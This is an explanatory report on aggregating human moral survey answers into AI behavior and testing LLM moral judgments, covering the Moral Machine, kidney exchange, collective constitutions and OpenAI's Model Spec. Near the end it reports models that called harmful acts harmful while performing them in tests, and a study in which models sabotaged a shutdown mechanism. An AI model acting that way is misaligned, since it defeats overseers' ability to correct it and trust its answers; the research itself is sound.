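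In one respect the argument is harder to make here than in ethics, because there is an independent way to check whether Alice is worried, while people disagree about whether there is one for moral judgments. A developer can compare methods of revising beliefs by how often they lead to true ones, and a method can do well on that test without being popular. The best method will also vary with the subject. Elio and Pelletier mention databases with a rule that managers earn more than the people they manage. A new entry that breaks this rule may well be a typing error, and a system that had learned to give up rules would accept the error and drop a useful check.

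We can reject human practice as the standard without accepting the classical theory. Without depending on a survey of how people reason, Doyle's *Rational Belief Revision* (1991) argues that the classical theories set unnecessarily strong standards for correct revisions. It rebuilds those theories around an economic idea of rationality.

*The case for psychologism in default and inheritance reasoning* (Pelletier and Elio, 2005) defends a closer connection between logic and psychology in reasoning with rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly." Human practice plausibly matters more here than in mathematics, because no proof can settle when an exception is important enough to mention. Yet *Human nonmonotonic reasoning* (Ford, 2005) reports three studies in which people had considerable difficulty with problems where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. If a developer of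 a medical system wanted to learn from human practice, it would be better to study doctors whose revised diagnoses turn out to be right than people who answer an online survey.

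## How scenario answers have been turned into model behavior

The most direct way to build people's answers into a machine is to estimate a weight for each feature, as the kidney researchers did, and let the machine choose the option with the highest total. Some members of the Moral Machine team did this for driverless cars.

### Averaging 1.3 million players

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) started with 18.3 million choices from the game, about 14 per player. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many elderly men were in the group, whether the group was inside the car and whether it was crossing legally. They then estimated each player's weights with a formula much like the one for the kidney pairs.

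Consulting 1.3 million models during a crash would take too long, so the researchers averaged all the players' weights in advance. A car that can't avoid a collision applies the average weights to each possible outcome and picks the one with the highest total. The researchers meant this as a last resort, for cases that neither better driving nor the law could settle.

They also proved that almost any common voting rule would pick the same winner from the averaged model. The rules agree only because the averaging has already replaced the voters with a single set of weights, which gives each option just one score. Those scores can't represent a disagreement like the one on the transplant committee, where each patient lost to another by two votes to one.

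To test the shortcut, the researchers compared the averaged model with a simulated election among the individual players' models in 3,000 dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. So averaging loses little if the individual models are right, which is less clear. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, models based on 30 choices per voter found the correct group winner 84.3% of the time, but real players made only about 14 choices each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across players. Random mistakes should cancel out, but a bias that most players share, such as one caused by the lack of an equal-treatment option, won't.

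Averaging can also be hard on minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examined a population made up of two groups and found that the smaller group wins less than its share of the disputes between them, even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose 70% of voters care only about saving lives and 30% care only about who is obeying the law. The average weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the minority wins only when the difference in lawfulness is more than 7/3 the size of the difference in lives. If we plot each dispute as a point, with lives on one axis and lawfulness on the other, and every direction is equally common, the minority's share of wins is:

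arctan(0.3 / 0.7) / 90° = 23.2° / 90° = 26%

A separate majority vote on each dispute would be harsher, because the 30% would lose every time.

Some of the same researchers later applied the method to a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, and many answered up to 100 questions. The models of these voters predicted about 90% of their choices. This is a much better use of the method than the car, since the voters knew the decision well and had a stake in it.

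### Kidney weights that only break ties

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's answers only to break ties. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors. Software looks for the set of trades that produces the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, while two other patients each have blood type B and a type A donor. Only one of those two can trade with the first patient, and ordinary software picks one for no medical or moral reason. The researchers made that choice with weights based on the public's answers, and because the weights only broke ties, they could never reduce the number of transplants.

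To decide which features should count, the researchers asked 100 people to list four that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Eighty responses favored counting age, 53 favored counting behavior that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 favored counting general health. Only 18 favored counting dependents, so the researchers left them out. P14's reason for choosing Patient A would therefore have had no influence. The researchers admit that people answer an open question with whatever comes to mind, and that they had mentioned age as an example.

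Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56%, ahead of a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer at 44%. The researchers chose weights that reproduce how often people prefer each patient:

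P(A is preferred to B) = A's weight / (A's weight + B's weight)

If 90% of people prefer the younger patient, that patient's weight is nine times the older one's. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this doesn't make saving the younger patient nine times as valuable to society. They're right, but this mattered little here because, in simulations, the order of the patients had much more effect than the exact weights. A developer can therefore tolerate quite large errors in the weights if they don't change the order. Using the weights at all made a big difference to patients whose blood types made them hard to match.

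Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say a real exchange would have to involve doctors, policymakers and patients. Survey participants were also thinking about a waiting list and a single kidney, whereas patients in an exchange each bring a donor, and people might think this changes who deserves priority.

### Training on everyday judgments

Fitted weights work only for cases that share the same features. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a language model trained to judge everyday situations described in ordinary words. For example, it could approve of helping a friend but not of helping a friend spread fake news.

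Delphi was trained on 1.7 million crowdworkers' judgments from existing datasets about social norms, moral stories and social bias. Its developers used the judgments unchanged, without taking a vote or an average across the whole set. Larger datasets had more influence on the training, so the datasets' relative sizes determined how the judgments were weighted, and no one had chosen those weights on moral grounds. In the main check, human raters accepted about 92% of Delphi's answers.

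Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticized the project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). One of their main objections was that the training data described what some people think, but Delphi's answers read as verdicts about what is right. A 92% acceptance rate can't justify this step from "people gave this answer" to "the system ought to act on it", because the raters might share the crowdworkers' mistakes. Talat and colleagues also thought machine ethics should focus on transparency and accountability in actual uses of AI rather than on automating moral judgment.

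The later account, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, is more careful. It describes Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States. This narrower description is an improvement because developers can test such a prediction, but have no agreed way to test a moral verdict. The paper also reports that Delphi had limited cultural awareness and absorbed social biases, and it recommends combining learned judgments with explicit principles, an idea taken from Rawls.

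### Letting the public write the principles

Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models partly through *Constitutional AI*, in which a model judges answers against written principles and learns from those judgments. In 2023 it worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to let about 1,000 Americans supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

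Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, rather than judging scenarios, and could add statements of their own. They cast about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. *C3AI* (2025) explains that the researchers then grouped the chosen statements by hand, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on those principles.

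The researchers compared this model with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes this as a sign that alignment could be more democratic, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because looking for agreement in both groups lets the smaller group block a principle, which a simple majority vote wouldn't. But the smaller group still can't secure a principle that the larger one dislikes, and people whose views don't form a group of their own get no protection.

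The comparison covered the models' overall performance. According to *C3AI*, nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

### One set of answers, three winners

How people's answers are combined can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose 100 people, 60 in group 1 and 40 in group 2, use a scale from −10 to +10 to rate three ways of breaking a tie between kidney patients.

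- **Younger patient first.** Everyone in group 1 and 10 people in group 2 support this. Supporters rate it +3 and opponents −5.
- **Parents first.** In group 1, 24 people support this, as do 16 in group 2. Supporters rate it +10 and opponents −1.
- **Longest wait first.** In group 1, 39 people support this, as do 26 in group 2. Supporters rate it +2 and opponents −1.

To measure agreement across groups, we can multiply the share of supporters in group 1 by the share in group 2.

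| Tie-breaker | Total support | Average rating | Agreement across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient first | **70%** | 0.60 | 1.00 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Parents first | 40% | **3.40** | 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 |
| Longest wait first | 65% | 0.95 | **0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42** |

A developer who counts supporters would favor the young, one who averages the ratings would favor parents, and one who multiplies to find agreement across groups would go by waiting time. Counting treats people equally, averaging takes account of how much they care, and multiplying avoids rules that one group would feel were imposed on it. Averaging is the easiest to manipulate, because people can exaggerate their ratings.

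Even the list of options can change the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues show this with the *Borda count*, which awards points for each position in a ranking. Half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With four points for first place and none for last, x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v are no longer available, y beats x by 3 to 2, although no voter's ranking of the remaining options has changed. A car could face this problem whenever a swerve stops being possible. The averaged model avoids it, since removing an option doesn't affect the other options' scores.

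### Asking which value is wiser

All these rules count the views people already hold. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman wanted to find out which views people think are better. They asked 500 Americans how an AI should respond to three divisive messages, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person about what mattered in the situation and summarized the answer as a value.

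Participants then looked at pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from the first to the second had become wiser. The resulting *moral graph* links each value to any value that people considered wiser in the same context. A value can therefore rank highest even if few people start with it. If 400 people start with "follow the rules" and 100 with "help her think for herself," the second can still rank higher, as long as most of the 400 agree that it is wiser.

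About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't won. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves often rose to the top, although the researchers hadn't given those women extra votes. This is encouraging for people who want experience to count without appointing experts. But the chatbot helped put the values into words, so participants may partly have been agreeing with its phrasing. The trial also produced only a graph, and no model was trained on it.

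### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 messages from imaginary users, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

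People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may have nothing to do with the Model Spec, because the model had already learned from data about human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings. Researchers could estimate its influence by having the model rank the responses again without the Model Spec.

Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. In the first, software looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant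 to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the software had missed.

Staff then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, lists the outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed on any political topic | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
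| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of individualized persuasion on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already favored this in principle but wanted better safeguards first |

The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October contains the new political wording. It allows a persuasive speech for a candidate but not a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities, and it still bars erotica in most contexts. So OpenAI used the public's answers to clarify an existing rule, but kept both restrictions that many participants disliked.

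OpenAI had a fair reason to be cautious about political content. A participant who approves of one tailored letter hasn't considered what would happen if a model wrote ten million of them. But the company could have asked participants about that, and it didn't show them its final proposals either, so it is hard to say whether the public would have accepted its reasons.

### Criteria instead of rankings

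A ranking doesn't show why someone preferred a response. In the same study, participants had also rated possible criteria for a good response and written their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned these into a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 messages. Each criterion's influence depends on how highly people rated it and how many people did so:

influence = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

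A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average gets 5 × 2 = 10. Participants couldn't see each other's additions, so a criterion that one person writes and rates 10 also gets 10 × 1 = 10. The formula gives a lot of influence to anyone who writes a criterion and rates it highly.

The researchers also made a shorter version, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per message. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. One message came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted the assistant to state a clear moral objection, and others wanted a neutral tone. The short version includes neither request, though it tells the assistant to challenge the stereotype. A developer who saw only the short version wouldn't know that people had disagreed about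 the tone.

To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the messages. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, including among people who hadn't taken part before. The scores matched about 75% of comparisons in the group's combined ranking. This makes them useful for predicting a crowd's preferences but weak for predicting one user's. OpenAI used the criteria to score existing models and did not report training a model on them.

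Of the participants in the exercises described here, only the food charity's discussed cases with one another. The others voted, ranked or wrote on their own, or talked to a chatbot. The evidence that giving reasons helps is therefore mostly about what researchers learned, such as the point about suicidal intent, and doesn't show whether people would change their answers after hearing someone else's reasons. The moral graph comes closest to showing this, since participants had to consider values other than their own.

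### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's current principles, names the company's staff and several Claude models among its contributors and acknowledges external reviewers. Anthropic did not put these principles to a vote. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to create training data and rank responses. The constitution has a few fixed prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons, but mostly explains the reasons for its guidance instead of listing rules.

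Explanations should help models handle cases that the writers didn't foresee. A model given only the rule "younger patient first" has no basis for making an exception when the younger patient would gain fewer years from a kidney transplant. If it is also told that the rule is meant to save as many years of life as possible, it can work out that the older patient should get the kidney. But a model with more room to interpret its guidance is harder to predict.

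OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone can't settle disputes about values, and that people can't debate where the limits should be if the only instruction is to be "helpful and safe." But the Model Spec also gives reasons, and OpenAI expects good judgment to matter more as models become more autonomous. At both companies, staff have the final say.

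A developer needs different survey data to write a document that gives reasons than to write a list of rules. A popular answer can become a rule almost unchanged, but it doesn't show which reason to give, because 70% support for the younger patient could rest on any of several principles. The document's writers would have to ask participants why they chose as they did, then test each explanation on a new pair of patients for whom the explanations predict different choices.

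## Does a model that gives the right answers also act on them?

The obvious way to check whether a language model has learned how people choose between kidney patients is to hold back some of their choices from training and count how often the model picks the same patient. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Gets the Kidney?* with 132 people, who each judged 40 pairs of patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. They trained four freely available models on each person's first 30 choices and tested them on the remaining 10.

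The most accurate model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of those choices before the training and 77% afterward, but a simple decision tree fitted to the same choices reached 78%.

However, the held-back answers have the same faults as the training answers. For example, many participants might have refused to take a patient's drinking into account if the survey had let them. Both sets of answers would then exaggerate how much people care about drinking, and the model would score higher for learning the mistake. The check is also a vignette, so it shows which patient the model names when asked, but a hospital also needs to know what the model does when it reads records, drafts rankings and sends them to staff.

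Even within vignettes, a model can roughly match how often people give an answer and still get individual cases wrong. In another version of the survey, people could choose to flip a coin. The models never chose the coin before training. Afterward they chose it roughly as often as people did, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

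### Firmer answers than people give

Dickerson and colleagues also tested models with no special training on kidney choices, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2024 and 2025. Across 14 pairs of patients, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. Each model answered the same pairs 60 times and gave its less common answers between 0.24% and 6.19% of the time, depending on the model.

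This compares a crowd with a single system, and one person asked 60 times would also vary less than a crowd. The researchers defend the comparison because a hospital would probably consult one model repeatedly. A hospital might welcome the consistency, since similar patients would get similar treatment. But staff could mistake a firm answer for a sign that the public agrees.

When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, the models rarely chose it. Replacing that option with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference to most of them.

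The models also weighed the patients' features differently than people did. On the 28 comparisons from the kidney exchange study by Freedman's team, they agreed with people about the two best and two worst candidates, but many gave light drinking more weight than youth, the reverse of people's ranking. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people made an exception when the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

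On the pairs from Boerstler's stability study, the models matched people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but on several controversial pairs most models favored the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time. Those weights would tend to favor P5's answer over that of the twelve interviewees who chose Patient A. A developer who tested a model only on easy pairs would have missed these differences.

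### Models as players of the Moral Machine

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 written versions of the game's accidents. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended this to 52 models, up to GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3. Each model judged between 5,000 and 50,000 accidents by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2," and the researchers calculated AMCEs as the original team did for people.

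| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over large people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

GPT-4 mostly had the same preferences as people, but stronger ones. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a model should match how often people make each choice or always follow the majority. An AMCE of 0.6 means that people spared the human 80% of the time. If 80% of people would do so in every such accident, a car that followed the majority would always spare the human, and its AMCE would be 1. By the same logic, if 55% of people favored women, the car would always spare women, and most people reject that when a survey lets them choose equal treatment.

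The numbers may also be partly an accident of how the researchers built the scenarios. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that Takemoto's software had not distributed the features evenly between the two cases. Choosing Case 1 spared the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" without reading further would therefore seem to have a preference for saving more lives, with an AMCE of:

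0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50

This is too small to explain GPT-4's figures above 0.9, but the smaller figures are less reliable. The problem was worse for passengers and pedestrians, because Case 1 spared the same group in all 24,831 relevant accidents. The 52-model study reports using the earlier method to generate scenarios, so it may have the same fault. In that study, one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers (−0.7) and a later version strongly favored pedestrians (0.7). The update may have changed how the model weighs the two groups, or only which case label it tends to pick.

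*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) avoided this fault by showing every accident in both orders. It tested 19 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, in 107 languages. On its measure of distance from human preferences, which runs from 0 to about 2.45, Llama 3.1 70B was one of the closest models overall. It scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Some of this variation may come from the translations, which were done with Google Translate, but a company that tested only in English could easily miss a difference of this size.

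### Refusing to choose

Models often declined to say who should die. When Oh and Demberg reran the Llama 2 test, they left out the roughly 20% of answers that didn't clearly pick a case. Jin and colleagues reduced refusals by starting the answer themselves, up to the words "it should save," so the model had little left to do except name someone. Like the Moral Machine's forced choice, both methods discard a response that may matter.

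Whether GPT-4o shows unequal preferences between countries can depend on whether it can give a neutral answer. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had reported that the model valued lives differently by nationality, placing Americans below Chinese people and Chinese people below Pakistanis. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint and also found unequal preferences. When the paper added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

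The result undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o would treat nationalities equally in a task with no neutral option, such as deciding which of two emergency requests to forward first.

### Other labels, other answers

Oh and Demberg then tested whether small changes to a question would change the answers of four open models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. They rewrote balanced accidents in 16 ways, for example by swapping the order, replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)," or changing the punctuation between sections. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of cases. None of the others exceeded 1.3%.

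Requiring 16 identical answers is a strict test, and the results for individual features are more informative. For each accident, the researchers compared the answer to the original description with the answers to two reworded versions, one for each style of label, and counted a change unless all three agreed. If each answer were a coin toss, this method would count a change 75% of the time.

| Accident differs only in | Llama 3.1 70B: answers that changed |
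|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Number of lives | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Age | 59% |
| Sex | 70% |

The model had a fairly steady preference for saving humans and for saving more lives, but its choices based on sex were hardly more consistent than chance. The models also did well across different wordings when an accident had an obviously better outcome, so they could follow the instructions and their trouble was with the dilemmas themselves.

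Jin and colleagues found more consistency when they paraphrased accident scenarios for Llama 3 8B and 70B in 14 languages. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of five paraphrases got the same answer, compared with 37.5% for coin tosses. Option labels may partly explain why the two findings differ. In Oh and Demberg's tests, swapping the labels reversed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, while changing the punctuation reversed about 11%. Jin and colleagues listed the options as bullet points without labels.

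Whether a question calls for a "yes" or a "no" can also affect a model's advice. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. The models tended to answer "no" even after the researchers rephrased a question so that "no" meant the opposite, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). People showed no such tendency. The models also recommended inaction more often than people did. Both biases recurred in a second study, with 474 new participants, and in a third that used everyday stories from Reddit.

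Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but neither the original model nor a version trained on data from psychology experiments did. Chatbot training, which was supposed to make the model's behavior acceptable, therefore seems to have caused the biases. A developer who trains a model on survey answers and then gives it ordinary chatbot training can't assume that the answers will still have the same effect on the model.

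A model can also be too rigid. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama 20 business decisions, and added circumstances that might justify a different recommendation. After alignment training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation than before. A model that always favored Patient A would pass every test that only changed the wording, but a hospital would want the model's answer to change if Patient A no longer needed a kidney.

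Companies have since replaced most of these models, but it would be risky to assume that the newer ones are steadier. In the 52-model study, updates moved some models closer to people and others further away. In the 2026 study of severity rankings, swapping two stories still usually changed the result. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that for 37.9% of its Reddit dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after superficial edits but changed with the narrator's point of view.

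### A choice in a story is still an answer

Some researchers now test whether models show the gap that economists find between what people say and what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) treats the principles a model gives when asked a general question as its stated preferences, and its choices in detailed scenarios as its revealed preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between the two. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares what a model judges right, what it predicts people would do and what it decides itself, and finds that the three differ.

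These comparisons are useful because a developer can't rely on a model's description of its principles to predict its choices. But a choice in a written scenario reveals less than the economists' term "revealed preference" suggests. A model that reads about two patients and writes "B" has only answered another vignette, since its answer doesn't decide who gets a kidney.

Researchers can get closer to a model's real conduct by giving it a task and recording what it does. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model that had acted harmfully in one of the institute's tests often called such acts harmful when asked about them separately. Anyone who relied on those answers would have thought the model safer than it was.

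A model might give the right answers but not act on them for several reasons, even if it has no settled aim to deceive. For example, a direct question makes the moral issue obvious, but in a long task the same issue may appear in one line of a file while the instructions are all about finishing the job. For the kidney system, a closer test would give the model full patient records, ask for a ranking and let the model file it through imitation hospital software. The researchers would then compare each ranking with the model's answer to a vignette about the same two patients.

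Researchers would have to compare each vignette answer with the model's choice in the matching task. Suppose the model favors the patient who has waited longer in 70 of 100 vignettes, and also in 70 of the 100 matching tasks. The totals agree, but the model could have contradicted its answers in as many as 60 cases, if the 30 exceptions in the vignettes and the 30 in the tasks were all different cases.

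People may also refuse to let a system act for them even when they like its answers. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built three AI advisors for each of 121 participants. One recommended the decision that the participant's values favored, one appealed to the participant's values, and one did both. Participants then chose which advisor, if any, they would use in new tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about which advisor to consult and 38% of choices about which to let act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution.

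### Models in place of survey respondents

If models answer vignettes somewhat as people do, a developer might survey models instead of people, since models are cheaper and don't drop out. Some evidence suggests that models can reproduce published findings. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced a classic difference between how people judge sacrificing someone by pushing them and doing so from a distance. Many of the 52 Moral Machine models also favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

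Models often get the size of an effect wrong, which is harder to reproduce than its direction. GPT-4's preference for women was about four times as strong as people's, and the kidney models showed far less disagreement than the public. Simulating more respondents doesn't fix this. Suppose 60% of people would choose Patient A, but a model chooses A 99% of the time. Simulating ten thousand respondents would reduce the margin of error to about 0.2 points, but the estimate of support for A would still be about 99%.

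Telling the model whom to imitate doesn't reliably fix this. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large to answer opinion questions as people from 15 countries would. The average distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.1 times the average distance between two countries' answers. With prompts tuned on real answers to half the questions, the ratio was still 1.9. So a country's answers were, on average, closer to another country's answers than to a model's imitation of them.

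Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, warn against replacing human participants with models. Dickerson and colleagues cite that paper's finding that small changes to a prompt can substantially alter the answers, even from a model trained specifically to imitate human judgments.

A more accurate imitation of people's answers would still not be independent evidence of what they want. A model's answers come from text that people have already written and from its developer's later training. If it reproduces a famous trolley result, it may have learned the result from descriptions of the experiment. If it contradicts a survey, only more answers from people can show which is wrong. If a company trains a model to favor younger patients and then uses it to simulate the public, the simulated public will tend to approve of the company's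 choice. Simulated respondents are more useful for testing a questionnaire, for instance to find an ambiguous description of two kidney patients before anyone pays 1,000 people to read it.

### Why developers still use scenario tests

A developer can run thousands of scenario tests in an afternoon without endangering anyone. These tests are much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Oh and Demberg showed that a model's apparent concern for the elderly was unreliable by changing only the labels. A hospital would not need a field trial to reject a system that picks a different patient when "Case 1" becomes "(A)."

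Passing is harder to interpret. If a model gets through 3,000 scenarios without a failure, and someone drew them at random from a larger set, then its failure rate on that set is probably below 0.1%:

3 / 3,000 = 0.001

A model's right answers to vignettes are strong evidence about how it will respond to similar written scenarios, but little evidence about how it will act in a task where it has to identify the moral problem unprompted.

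A failed test can mislead too, as with the neutral midpoint in the test of GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities. But a false pass is more serious because it could determine who gets a kidney, whereas a false alarm means the developer has to run a second test with another format or a realistic task.

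## Proposed standards for letting scenario data shape a model

A hospital could run every check described so far on its kidney survey and ranking software and still not know how many they must pass before the survey may influence a ranking. Economists faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when the American government had to decide whether answers to hypothetical questions could help set the damages for an oil spill.

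### Survey answers in oil-spill claims

Courts can use market prices to estimate what a spill costs fishermen or hotel owners. A spill can also be a loss to people who will never visit the coast but are glad it's there. That loss has no market price, so economists estimate it with *contingent valuation*, a survey method in which researchers typically describe a program to prevent such damage and ask people what they would pay for it.

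After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, Exxon's consultants collected evidence that the method was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for assessing damages, asked a panel of experts for advice. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, took the criticism seriously. In one study they discuss, people said they would pay as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. The survey had described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so people may have thought the two programs were practically the same. The panel still found the result worrying. It argued that when there is no real behavior to compare with the answers, they should at least be consistent with each other.

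The panel therefore set conditions. Researchers should randomly select participants from a defined population, check that they understood and believed the scenario, and ask why they voted as they did. They should offer a "no-answer" option and ask why people chose it, to distinguish indifference from boredom or wanting more time. They should also average the results of separate samples taken at different times. Until good reference surveys existed, the burden of proof would be on the survey's designers. The panel would consider the findings unreliable if many people refused to answer or didn't believe the scenario.

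A survey that met these conditions could be the "starting point" of a court's assessment, but the court would still hear expert witnesses and arguments from both sides. The panel rejected the view that such surveys contain no useful information, but it never suggested that a judge should simply adopt the average answer. This role seems about right for moral vignettes too.

### What changed in the later guidance

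Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, updated the advice with 23 recommendations covering both contingent valuation and choices between options with several features. They dropped the panel's preference for personal interviews, which researchers had never widely adopted, and asked for more preparation before the survey, including at least four to six focus groups in most cases.

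Unlike the panel, they don't think every survey needs a no-answer option. In studies of yes-or-no votes on a public program, people who would have chosen "no answer" mostly voted "no" when that option wasn't available, so removing it made little difference. Offering it can also let people avoid the effort of deciding.

For moral vignettes, the panel's advice to offer a neutral option is safer. A wetland survey without one still lets people vote to leave things as they are, but a vignette that makes them choose between saving men and saving women gives them no such alternative. When Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, nearly everyone chose it. Johnston's team is right that some people may choose a neutral option to avoid thinking, so researchers should ask everyone who chooses it for their reasons, as the panel proposed.

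Another recommendation is to make the survey *consequential*, meaning that participants think their answers might influence a real decision and, in a survey about payment, that they would really have to pay. There is evidence that people answer more truthfully under these conditions. A hospital could tell participants that its transplant committee will read the results, if this is true. It should also be careful with rating scales, because a participant who expects to influence the committee can give an extreme rating without giving anything up.

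Johnston and colleagues also recommend judging a survey by the weight of evidence rather than by a single test. They think the amount of bias a user can tolerate depends on the decision. The same kidney survey might be good enough to show a committee which cases divide the public, but not to decide who gets a kidney.

### Matching claims about AI to evidence

A recent proposal applies similar reasoning to research on whether AI models deceive people, resist being shut down or otherwise misbehave in humanlike ways. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many such studies claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

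- **Behavioral:** the model does a certain thing at a certain rate, in a stated setting and by a stated method of scoring.
- **Functional:** the behavior reliably has a harmful effect in realistic use, across different users and wordings.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** a particular cause, inside or outside the model, produces the behavior.

One study described models' sabotage of a shutdown mechanism as self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. The finding that the models sabotaged the mechanism still held, but the self-preservation explanation was doubtful. Scoring can matter as much as interpretation. When Gupta and colleagues varied the scoring model and the cut-off for one set of model answers, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

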